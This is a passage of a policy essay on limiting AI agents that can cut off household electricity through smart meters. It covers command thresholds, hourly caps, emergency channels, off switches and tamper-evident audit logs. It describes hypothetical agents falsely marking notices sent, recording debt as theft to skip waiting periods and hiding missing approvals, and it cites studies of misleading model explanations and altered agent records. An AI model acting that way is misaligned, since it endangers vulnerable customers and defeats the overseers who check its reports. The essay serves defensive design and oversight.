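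But a valid signature shows only who sent a command, not whether the disconnection is justified. If a supplier's billing software signs whatever arrives, an agent connected to that software can cut off anyone without having the signing key. Human attackers can use the same route. Penny Brown, the DCC's chief operating officer, told a House of Commons committee in June 2025 that attackers were more likely to come in through employees than through meters. So the signing program has to check the reason for a disconnection as well as the sender.

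Permissions also fail when the utility overlooks a way to cut off power, such as switching a home to prepayment or setting its supply limit so low that nothing works. The utility has to list every command that can leave a home without power and require a separate signature for each one.

### Britain's thresholds

The Smart Energy Code, the rulebook for the British network, classes the commands that could do the most harm as critical. According to the Code's *SECMP0008*, a proposal to change the alerts, suppliers and the DCC must each set thresholds for how many critical commands of each type may go out in a given time. The DCC holds any commands above a threshold on its own computers, so they never reach a home.

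Under the Smart Energy Code's *Threshold Anomaly Detection Procedures*, the DCC tells the supplier which commands it has held and keeps them available for 120 hours. The supplier must investigate, then return a digitally signed file that marks each command "Release" or "Delete". If the supplier does nothing, the DCC archives the commands and deletes them 30 days later, and the customers keep their power. The procedure allows no exceptions. Suppliers also set a lower warning threshold, which triggers a notice but doesn't hold any commands.

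Until June 2023, a supplier that left a critical command out of its threshold file could send that command any number of times, according to Smart DCC's *Anomaly Detection Threshold (ADT) June 2023 Release user guidelines* (2023). The DCC now treats a missing threshold as zero, so it holds even the first command. A billing system could use a similarly safe default for medical flags. If it had treated a blank expiry date as "still protected", the couple with the ventilator in the earlier example would have kept their power.

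The weak point is that suppliers choose their own thresholds. If a threshold looks too high against the DCC's guidance, the DCC phones a senior officer at the supplier, using contact details it already has. If the officer confirms the threshold, the DCC must apply it. Smart DCC's guide illustrates the file format with a sample line that allows 999,999 commands of one type in a day. A supplier with a million customers that used a threshold that high would have almost no limit of its own. The DCC's own thresholds would still apply, because a supplier can't change them.

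Even a threshold that the supplier chose is useful against a faulty agent. Changing it requires a file signed by a named officer, which the DCC has up to 72 hours to process, or 24 if the supplier can justify the urgency. An agent that hit the threshold couldn't raise it itself unless somebody had given it the officer's key.

The release step fails if an officer marks 2,000 held commands "Release" without reading them. The thresholds also count each type of command separately, so a supplier could stay under its thresholds for disconnections and for switches to prepayment while the total number of homes at risk doubled. A utility designing its own system should count both types together.

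### Fifty commands a second

A command limit caps how many disconnection commands can go out in a given time, and it is enforced outside the system that requests them. Suppose a utility with 1,000,000 meters normally disconnects 400 customers in a working day, or about 50 an hour, and a fault or an attacker makes its system send 50 commands a second. If the meter network can keep up, the commands reach every meter in 20,000 seconds, or 5 hours and 33 minutes.

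A system that sends r disconnection commands an hour for T hours before someone stops it cuts off rT homes, or every home if there are fewer than rT. With a limit of c disconnections an hour, it can cut off at most c homes for each hour or part of an hour, since it could reach the hourly limit in the first few seconds. The fault or the attacker determines r, but the utility chooses c in advance, without time pressure. The table shows the effect of a limit of 100 an hour, twice the normal rate, and of adding a second limit of 600 in any 24 hours.

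| Time before somebody stops it | No limit | 100 an hour | 100 an hour and 600 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 30,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 hour | 180,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 hours | 540,000 | 300 | 300 |
| 24 hours | 1,000,000 | 2,400 | 600 |
| A weekend (60 hours) | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 1,800 |

The limit has most of its effect in the first hour, but the daily limit matters over the weekend. A ban on disconnecting customers for debt outside office hours, like Australia's, would reduce the last row to zero if the same separate system enforced it.

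If the limiter queued the excess commands and sent them at 100 an hour, the fault would continue for 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months. It would be better for the limiter to block all further disconnections and alert somebody when the 101st order arrives. At 50 commands a second, that would happen after about two seconds, with 100 homes cut off.

A limit on sending commands can still leave a gap if meters can store them for later. British meters have a clock that lets them carry out some commands at a set time. If a utility's meters accepted scheduled cuts, an attacker could send 500 a day for a month, all dated for the same evening, and open 15,000 switches at once. The limit would have to apply both when commands are sent and when the cuts take effect.

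Command limits don't stop wrongful disconnections that stay below them. An agent that wrongly cut off 10 homes a day would reach 2,500 in a working year without setting off an alarm. If a manager gave it a list of 400 people who had signed a petition, it could cut them all off without exceeding an ordinary day's total. California's annual caps limit the yearly total but not the number of disconnections in one morning.

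The utility will also reach the limit for legitimate reasons, such as when a winter ban on disconnections ends and a backlog has built up. Managers will then want to raise the limit, perhaps permanently. A temporary increase would be safer, with a named person responsible for it and the old limit returning automatically after a week.

### When the grid needs cuts in minutes

An hourly limit on disconnections designed for debt collection would be too slow for a grid emergency. At 100 cuts an hour, a grid operator would have needed nearly six weeks to cut off the about 100,000 customers who lost power around New Orleans in May 2025, and the grid might have collapsed first.

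Utilities that shed load with feeders and transmission breakers don't have this problem, since a limit on commands to meters doesn't affect the breakers. Britain can refuse all exceptions to its thresholds partly because network companies make emergency cuts at substations. The conflict arises if a utility sheds load house by house. Cutting off 100,000 homes in 30 minutes takes about 56 commands a second, slightly faster than the runaway system in the example, so nobody could tell the emergency from the attack by speed alone.

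Emergency cuts can go through a separate channel that has its own key and is under operator authority. A certified control room operator would open it after receiving an order from the grid operator. The channel would accept only homes on a list that staff had drawn up and checked beforehand, and it would stop once it had shed the megawatts ordered. Each cut would expire after a set time, so the meter would restore the power even if the operator's computer failed. An AI agent could help prepare the list or suggest which homes to cut next, but neither it nor the billing office would have a key to the channel.

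Such a channel would be an obvious target. The attackers in Ukraine in 2015 worked through the electricity companies' own control systems, so access to an operator's screen must not be enough to open the channel. The utility could phone the grid operator back on a known number, or require a second signature from another control room. Either check takes a minute or two, which is acceptable when the deadline is 30 minutes. Relays that protect equipment act within a fraction of a second, too fast for either check, so they should stay outside the scheme.

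### When the list of protected customers is incomplete

Before the separate program signs a disconnection order, it should look up the address in the register of protected customers, check today's forecast and look for an open complaint. It has to fetch these facts itself, because an agent's summary could contain the same error as its decision.

The objection that registers leave people out is correct. Registration rates are hard to find, since a utility can't count people it has never heard from. The clearest admission of a gap comes from South Africa, where poor households can register for a free monthly allowance of electricity. In *Load Reduction Programme*, a March 2026 statement, electricity minister Ramokgopa acknowledged a significant gap between those who qualify and those who are registered, but gave no rate. That scheme is based on income, so the gap for medical registers could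 be larger or smaller.

American utilities could estimate how many people who use medical equipment that needs electricity are missing from their registers. The US health department publishes the number of people on Medicare who use such equipment in each ZIP code. If the department counts 200 people in a ZIP code and the utility has 30 on its register, most are missing. The comparison understates the gap because Medicare, a federal insurance programme, mainly covers people over 65, so the count leaves out most younger patients.

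Even an incomplete list can prevent many dangerous disconnections. Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that 20,000 of the utility's million homes contain somebody who depends on medical equipment, and that 12,000 of these, or 60%, are registered. At 400 disconnections a day, the utility cuts off about 10% of its customers in a working year. If the medical households fall behind as often as everyone else, 2,000 of them come up for disconnection. The check stops 1,200 of those cuts and misses the other 800. Abandoning it would put the 1,200 back in danger, but relying on it alone would leave the unregistered households exposed, so they need protection that works without a flag, such as a visit or a reduced supply.

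The register also needs protection. The agent should be able to add people to it but not remove them, and the program should stop all cuts if the register suddenly shrinks. If a new billing system dropped 4,000 of 12,000 flags overnight, no single account would look odd, but checking the total would reveal the fault before anyone lost power.

### Making a cut wait

The utility can impose a delay between a disconnection order and the command that carries it out, so that the customer has time to object. Many American rules already require 10 to 15 days' notice, and staff or software must count the days correctly. A system outside the AI could enforce the wait by not signing any command until the period has passed, and by freezing the order as soon as the customer complains, pays or reports an illness.

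A required delay between notice and disconnection works only if the agent can't start the waiting period itself. If the agent only has to tick a box marked "notice sent", it might tick the box for a letter that never went out. The system that holds the order should send the notice, or read the delivery record directly from the postal or text-message service. Even then, the system can't detect whether anyone read the message, so the delay protects people who open their post far better than it protects someone in hospital.

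A wait also gives the utility time to notice its own mistakes. If a fault sends notices to 5,000 customers who have paid, hundreds will probably call within a day or two, long before the first disconnection. A second, short notice on the day of disconnection would prompt some of the others to call. The utility should check the weather limit and the register again at the end of the wait, because both may have changed.

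An agent that can choose the reason code could still skip the wait by recording a debt as theft or a safety problem, so the signing program should accept those codes only with an inspection report that someone else filed.

### Limiting a home instead of cutting it off

A smart meter can also cap how much electricity a home uses at once, and South Africa is trying this on a large scale. Its state-owned power company, Eskom, has long used two kinds of planned outage that people often confuse. Load shedding responds to a national shortage of power. Load reduction protects overloaded local equipment by switching off whole feeders at busy times. Illegal connections often cause the overload, but households that pay for their electricity lose power too.

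Suppose a transformer can supply 250 kilowatts, and the 100 homes it serves would use 4 kilowatts each on a cold evening, or 400 in all. Under load reduction, all 100 homes lose power. If Eskom instead limits each home to 10 amperes, which is 2.3 kilowatts at South Africa's 230 volts, the total can't exceed 230 kilowatts. Each home can run its lights, refrigerator and television, but not a water heater and a stove.

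*Eskom Smart Metering*, a set of slides by Singh, describes how the company's meters work. The central system sends out the limit. If a home exceeds it, the meter automatically disconnects the home and later reconnects it. The meters also stagger the return of power to avoid a surge.

By January 2026 Eskom had installed 75,736 smart meters on the affected feeders, only 13.1% of its March target of 577,347 (Musgrave, 2026, *Eskom smart meter roll-out is badly behind*). ITWeb reported that the total would have been only about 401,000 even with all the delayed installations.

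The results nevertheless look good. Energize's *Load reduction lifted on 484 feeders* reported in June that 886,717 customers no longer faced load reduction and that Eskom had installed 409,011 smart meters on the programme's feeders. By 8 July the number had passed 1.1 million customers, about 65% of the target, according to Engineering News' *Five provinces now load reduction free* (2026). Eskom aims to end load reduction nationally by March 2027.

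Load limiting can't explain all of this. Even if all 409,011 meters had been on feeders that Eskom had already taken off the schedule, they would have covered fewer than half of the 886,717 customers. Eskom also added local power sources, strengthened its networks and registered more households for free electricity. The remaining areas may also be harder to take off the schedule. Energize's *1,1m customers removed from load reduction, Eskom says* lists 360 of 604 targeted feeders in Gauteng, the province that includes Johannesburg, as still on it. The published totals count customers on feeders that Eskom no longer switches off, but they don't show how often limited homes trip their meters or who lives in those homes.

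Load limiting doesn't work on households that bypass their meters, so their neighbours bear more of the reduction. It can also become a full cut. If someone on an oxygen machine turns on a heater and exceeds the limit, the meter cuts off both. Software that can set the limit to any value can also cut a household off by setting it to zero.

The utility could set a minimum in the meter or the signing program, such as France's one kilovolt-ampere, and let the AI agent propose reductions only down to that level. A person would have to order anything lower. If the agent picked the wrong house, the family would have a cold evening, but their refrigerator would probably still work and they would have time to call the utility.

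### Getting the power back automatically

A cut can also be set to end automatically. The meter could restore power after, say, two hours unless someone at the utility had confirmed the cut. That period would need to be shorter than the backup battery life of the medical equipment it is meant to protect, which may be only a few hours. A separate system could restore power when the customer pays, reports an illness or disputes the bill, or when a heat warning begins. Middle Tennessee Electric's system already does this for payments.

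Restoring power should need less permission than cutting it. Any call-centre worker should be able to do it without a supervisor, since a wrong restoration costs the utility a few dollars a day. The agent could be allowed to do it too. Thresholds should also be set so that they don't delay restoration. A supplier that had wrongly cut off 5,000 homes would want to send 5,000 restore commands at once, but if its own threshold for restoring were 500, the DCC would hold the rest. After the supplier sent its signed file, the DCC could take up to 24 hours to act on it.

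Restoring power can itself be dangerous, because someone may have left an electric hob on with a tea towel beside it. Britain's meters can therefore be "armed" instead of switched on, so that the power returns only when somebody in the home presses a button. Gas meters can be armed remotely but not turned on remotely, because a burner may have been left open, and the meter checks for an unexpected flow of gas when the supply restarts. Arming doesn't help someone who can't get to the meter. A utility should be able to switch electricity straight back on for a person who depends on electrical equipment, preferably with someone on the phone to them.

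Some restore commands will fail. If they failed as often as Middle Tennessee Electric's disconnect commands, about 1 in 20, about 15 of 300 wrongly disconnected homes would stay without power until staff noticed. The system has to list every home where power isn't confirmed to be back, and someone has to work through the list that night.

### Working without the agent

The last limit is the ability to switch the agent off. CISA advises operators to make sure that any process that uses AI can return to ordinary automation or manual work, to include steps for bypassing the AI in their emergency plans, and to insist that equipment suppliers let them disable AI features. The switch must remove the agent's access at the signing program or the network, since an agent that has gone wrong may not respond to a request to stop.

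The fallback for debt collection is easy, because the utility can stop disconnecting people for a week and its only loss is some extra unpaid electricity. It can't stop reconnecting them, though, so the clerks have to know how to find a customer's record and restore the supply without the agent, and some crews have to know how to do it at the meter. CISA warns that staff who depend on AI can lose the skills to run equipment by hand. Middle Tennessee Electric's crews now make so few trips to connect or disconnect meters that hardly any of them can be getting much practice.

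Remote control will never work on every meter. Brown told the committee that just over 2% of the meters on the British network had faults, which would be about 700,000, and that many needed replacing.

The command limit determines whether crews could reconnect homes by hand in a reasonable time if remote control failed altogether. Suppose the utility could send out 15 crews, each able to visit 20 homes a day. If 100 homes were cut off every hour for three hours, the crews could reconnect all 300 by the next evening. At 50 homes a second over the same three hours, they would need 1,800 days to reconnect all 540,000.

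## What should the log of a cut record, and who should check it?

An audit log records each order, who or what gave it, the reason for it and the result. Command limits can stop a runaway agent within seconds, but an agent that wrongly cuts off ten homes a day stays under the limits. The utility would need a good log to find those homes.

Few utilities may have such a log. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who thinks most utilities could not work out afterwards which data an AI system had used, what it had done and why. That is one person's judgement, and nobody seems to have published a survey testing it. Regulators don't know much more. New York's commission ordered its inventory of AI uses because it had no full picture of them. In March 2026, an Arizona commissioner opened an inquiry into AI at energy and water utilities (Arizona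 Corporation Commission, *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson Opens Formal Inquiry*, 2026).

Eric Swidey, whose company sells AI decision-making frameworks to regulated businesses, gives the example of an AI network security tool that reduces 10,000 events a day to 500 alerts. He thinks most utilities couldn't reconstruct why it dismissed the other 9,500. Swidey has a commercial interest in the problem, but there is independent evidence that the software behind agents contributes to it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 frameworks for running AI agents. In all of them, only the program that runs the agent writes the record, so an outsider can't check the record without trusting that program. When one framework was run as released, its records omitted requests the model had made in 19 of 28 runs but still looked complete. These were coding tasks, but a billing agent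 built on the same software would have the same gap.

### One disconnection on record

In the earlier example, a new billing system read the blank expiry date on a ventilator user's medical flag as "expired", and an agent cut off the household's power. The table shows what a full log of that cut might contain. The details are fictional.

| Part of the record | Entry | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
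| Case | Account ending 4471; $240 owed, 45 days overdue | Billing system |
| Status checks | No payment plan or open complaint; medical flag has a blank expiry date, read as expired; forecast high 61°F | The program that signs commands |
| Notice | Letter delivered 16 October; text message delivered 9 November | Postal and text-message services |
| Data read | 24 months of bills, three call notes and one email, with a saved copy of each | The software that fetches records for the agent |
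| Model | Supplier, model name, exact version and settings | The same software |
| Instructions in force | Collection rules, version 31, with the name of the manager who last changed them | The system that stores the rules |
| Options considered | Payment plan offered, no reply; supply limit rejected; disconnection proposed | The agent |
| Approval | Clerk 117 opened the case at 09:02:10, phoned without an answer and approved this cut at 09:06:48 | The approval system |
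| Command | Disconnect electricity, signed at 09:14:03 on 10 November | The program that signs commands |
| Meter response | Switch opened at 09:14:22 | The meter |
| Complaint | Call at 09:40: "My husband's ventilator has stopped" | The phone system |
| Restoration | Switch closed at 09:43:30; caller confirmed the power was back | The meter and the call-centre worker |

An investigator could find the cause of this cut in minutes. A search for other blank dates read as expired would list the other households affected by the same fault, and the utility could restore their service that day. If the log contained only "medical check passed", the utility would have to wait for those households to report their cuts.

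*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends recording most of these things, including the plans an agent rejected. Naming a writer for each entry is just as important. The agent writes only one row here, so it can't hide a missing approval by claiming that it had one. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which an agent emails a document to an outside address after somebody clicks "confirm" in its chat window. The company's separate authorisation system holds no approval for that recipient and document, so Zhao counts the email as a breach of company policy. A utility's approval system should likewise tie each approval to one account and one command.

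The log must also preserve the data as the agent read them, since staff may correct the flag before anybody investigates. Swidey points out that a model may have been retrained three times before an auditor asks about a decision. Dvorackova (2026) writes in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* that AI behaviour is hard to reproduce partly because models don't always give the same output, and partly because data, configurations and policies change. The logged instructions may be the only trace of a manager's abuse. If a manager added a list of 400 petition signers to the collection rules, every individual cut could look lawful, but version 31 would contain the list and the manager's name.

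### Why the agent's own explanation isn't proof

A language model can write a fluent reason for any decision, such as "45 days overdue and no reply to two messages". Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested how much such reasons reveal. They asked 18 models to decide cases in health, business and ethics and explain their answers. Other models then predicted what each one would decide in a slightly different case, with and without its explanation. If a is the share of correct predictions without the explanation and b the share with it, the score is

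(b − a) / (1 − a),

the fraction of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered. For example, going from 80% to 85% correct scores 0.25.

The scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations were informative, and they helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones. But between 5% and 15% of them were so misleading that every predicting model got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

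Researchers disagree about how much models can know about their own reasons. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models have no access to the processes that produce their answers, and that asking for an explanation may change the decision. Mayne and colleagues take the advantage of self-explanations as a sign that models have some private knowledge of themselves. Either way, a utility can't tell from the text which explanations are misleading. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models denied seeing a hint they had demonstrably used.

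Rerunning the case with a changed input gives better evidence. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that misstated the range of a computer function in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming the function's two parameters, originally called "max" and "min", reduced this to 1 in 30. An investigation of this kind cost $1 to $2. Tools that read the model's internal activity did not help other models predict such results.

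A utility that saved the case could rerun it several times with the medical flag restored, or with only the customer's ZIP code changed, and count how often the agent still proposed a cut. If changing the ZIP code made a big difference, the written reason about overdue bills would be incomplete at best. The test measures the agent's tendencies, so it can't prove what happened in the original run. It also works only if the supplier still has the same version of the model.

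### What linked hashes can and can't reveal

Somebody who has made a fatal mistake has a reason to edit the log. Linked hashes make such edits visible. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of text, and changing a single character produces a completely different code. The links work like this:

1. The program writes the first entry, e₁, and calculates its hash, h₁.
2. It copies h₁ into the second entry and hashes the two together. In general, hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁), where H is the hash function.
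3. A week later, somebody changes the first entry from "blank expiry date" to "no flag on file".
4. An auditor recalculates h₁ from the altered text and gets a code that doesn't match the copy in the second entry.

A forger could recalculate all the later hashes too. Mixing a secret key into each hash prevents that, provided the forger doesn't have the key. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports 500 attempts to edit, delete, reorder or forge entries in short logs protected this way. The check detected all of them.

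The utility has the key, though. *BioFirewall* (2026) explains that whoever controls a log can rewrite it from any point and recalculate the chain. They can also drop the latest entries, because the first 900 entries of a valid 1,000-entry chain are themselves a valid chain. To guard against this, the utility can regularly give the latest hash and the number of entries to somebody else. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes systems that put the hash on a public blockchain, but a regulator's server would work as well. If the utility sent its hash every midnight, it could still alter today's entries undetected, but not yesterday's.

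A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody recorded or an entry that was false from the start. Dai and colleagues made one agent program omit the model's reply from its record in 14 runs and insert an invented sentence in another 14. All 28 records passed the hash-chain check. Careful reading isn't reliable either. In a separate test, people noticed the changes in 37% of altered records and wrongly suspected 10% of genuine ones.

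A second record, kept outside the agent's software, worked much better. Dai and colleagues compared the two records in both directions and caught 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 genuine records. Utilities already have a second record, because smart meters report when their switches open. If the agent's log lists 400 disconnections for a day and the meters report 403 switch openings, the three extra homes may have run out of prepaid credit or exceeded a supply limit, or someone may have sent commands by a route nobody had thought of. Staff should find out that evening, while they can still restore power before bedtime.

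### Who reads the log

The utility should do this matching every day because it can restore power fastest. But it has the most to lose from what it finds, so other people need access.

Regulators mostly see totals. The California Public Utilities Commission requires monthly disconnection reports from the four big companies and in 2025 added reconnections to them. These reports are a good model for reporting on agents, because a monthly form makes companies count the same things in the same way. A commission could add how many cuts an agent proposed, how many of those a clerk refused, how many proved wrong, and how long the wrongly disconnected homes were without power. The figures would need to be broken down by ZIP code and reason code, or the total could hide a sudden rise in cuts for suspected theft.

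Totals can still hide how a company treats people. According to Newsday, New York's regulator demanded debt-collection documents from 11 utilities after the newspaper reported on how PSEG Long Island collected from late payers. PSEG then suspended all residential shutoffs for non-payment while it investigated itself. Reporters had found a problem that the routine figures apparently hadn't shown.

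Outside auditors can look deeper, but they are slow. New York law allows a full audit of a large utility every five years, according to the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Public Service Commission to audit NYSEG, Rochester Gas and Electric* (2023). An audit of NYSEG and Rochester Gas and Electric began in 2016 and ended in early 2019, and the companies finished carrying out its 81 recommendations in March 2023. The commission chose an auditor for the next audit in September 2023, and the report came out in May 2025. Miller (2025) reported in *NYSEG And RG&E Audit Alleges Multiple Violations* that it faulted the companies' customer-service controls, among other things. An agent's instructions might change every week, so its auditor should have permanent access to the log.

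Zhao advises auditors to agree on what would count as proof before opening any records. A utility's claim that "a person approves every disconnection" is too vague to check. An auditor could test the claim that a named clerk approved every disconnection for debt from 1 to 31 March before the command went out, under version 31 of the rules. If the approval record is complete, one switch opening for debt without an approval disproves this claim. To confirm it, the auditor has to match every switch opening to an approval. If the utility has lost the approvals for 12 March, auditors should report that they can't settle the claim and treat the loss as a separate failing.

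Customers should be able to get the whole record of their own case in plain language, since they may be the only ones who know that the letter went to an old address.

### What 300 random cuts can show

An auditor can't investigate every cut, but checking a random sample can put an upper limit on the error rate. If a share p of all cuts is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen cuts include no wrong ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and n at 300, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. If the auditor finds no errors in 300 cuts, the true rate is probably below 1%, because a higher rate would produce that result less than one time in 20. For a sample without errors, the upper limit is roughly 3/n.

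| Errors found in 300 cuts | True error rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 5 | 3.5% |

A ceiling of 1% isn't very reassuring, because a company that makes 100,000 cuts a year could still make up to 1,000 wrong ones. To lower the ceiling to 0.1%, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 cuts without finding an error, which would take 1,500 hours at half an hour each.

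The arithmetic also assumes that the auditor recognises every wrong cut. If the auditor can find only a share d of them from the files, the upper limit on the error rate rises to 3/(nd). With d at 60%, a sample of 300 with no errors found shows only that the rate is probably below 1.7%. Phoning the customers in the sample would raise d, because some will mention an illness or a missing letter that the files don't record.

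A random sample of cuts will include few of the people most at risk. If 2% of cuts affect somebody who depends on medical equipment, a sample of 300 will contain about six such cuts. Finding no errors among those six is consistent with a true error rate of up to 39%. The auditor should take a separate, larger sample from the riskiest groups, such as cuts coded as theft, customers over 75, and homes where the power came back soon after a call about somebody's health.

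The auditor should also draw the sample from the meters' list of switch openings, because a sample drawn from the agent's log would miss any cut that the log left out. The utility should hand over the latest hash before it learns which cases the auditor has picked, so that it can't clean up the files for those cases before the audit.

### Privacy and retention

A log this detailed would list who has a ventilator, who is in debt and what customers told the call centre. It would be useful to burglars, debt buyers and abusive former partners. The utility should limit who can open it and record every search.

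*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) recommends keeping sensitive records private and letting outsiders see only their hashes. The program has to add a random number to simple facts before hashing them. Otherwise, anyone could hash "medical flag: yes" and "medical flag: no" and see which hash matched. Call notes and emails can go in separate files, with only their hashes in the chain, so the utility can delete a file without breaking the links.

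The EU's AI Act will generally require companies to keep logs for at least six months. SB 1011, the stalled California bill, did not specify how many years its audit trail had to be kept, according to the Senate committee's analysis. Neither is much of a guide to how long a utility should keep the record of a cut. It would be more sensible to keep the core record for as long as the customer can sue, which in England is usually six years for a contract claim. The utility could delete call recordings much sooner unless there is a complaint. It should keep saved copies of the data and the model's version at least until the outside auditor has finished reviewing that year.

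### Putting a wrong cut right

A customer who loses power needs to know why, and the reason should come from the checks recorded in the log, not from the agent's explanation. For the household with the ventilator, a useful message would give the $240 debt, the date of the notice, the fact that the company found no valid medical flag, and a phone number. A general message such as "Your account did not meet our criteria" would not show the family that the medical flag is what they need to dispute.

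The person who answers the customer must be able to restore the power immediately, before anyone decides who is right. California's reconnection deadlines start from a payment or an order to reconnect, so they don't protect a customer cut off over money they never owed until somebody accepts that the cut was a mistake. A reviewer who had no part in the original decision should then hear the appeal, with the whole record available.

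Compensation also affects whether a utility finds careful review worthwhile. In the Australian state of Victoria, a retailer that wrongly disconnects a customer must pay A$500 for each day without supply. Suppose a utility had to pay $500 for each wrong cut. In the earlier example, 28 reviewers caught 14 wrong cuts a day, which would save $7,000 in payments. Their 167 hours of work would cost about $6,700 at $40 an hour, slightly less than the review saved. If only half of the customers claimed, the review would save $3,500 and look like a waste of money. The utility should therefore pay automatically whenever the log shows that a cut was wrong.

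### When the agent comes from an outside supplier

One company may supply the agent and another the model inside it. The customer has a contract with neither, and shouldn't have to work out which of them made the mistake. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a man whom its chatbot had misled about a refund, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A utility that blamed its agent would probably lose too.

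The utility may have other defences. American utilities' terms of service often exclude liability for outages unless the company was grossly negligent. New York's highest court went further in 1985, holding that Con Edison owed no duty to a tenant who fell on dark common stairs during the 1977 blackout, because the landlord was the customer for the building's common areas. A lodger on an oxygen machine might face the same argument if the account is in the landlord's name. But the court was worried about unlimited claims after a city-wide blackout, and a deliberate cut to a single home doesn't raise that worry.

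New EU product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, count software as a product. Somebody injured by a defective agent could sue its maker. If the maker refuses to obey a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court can presume that the product was defective.

Whether the utility or its supplier pays for a wrongful cut should depend on the cause. The utility should pay if its new billing system lost the medical flag, and the supplier should pay if the agent ignored a valid one. If the supplier replaced the model overnight without telling anyone, the contract has to settle who pays. The log is the only way to tell these cases apart, and the utility may not have all of it. Piernot observes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Before signing, a utility should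 therefore insist that the supplier keeps old model versions, announces changes, and hands over the records of any disputed cut within a day or two.
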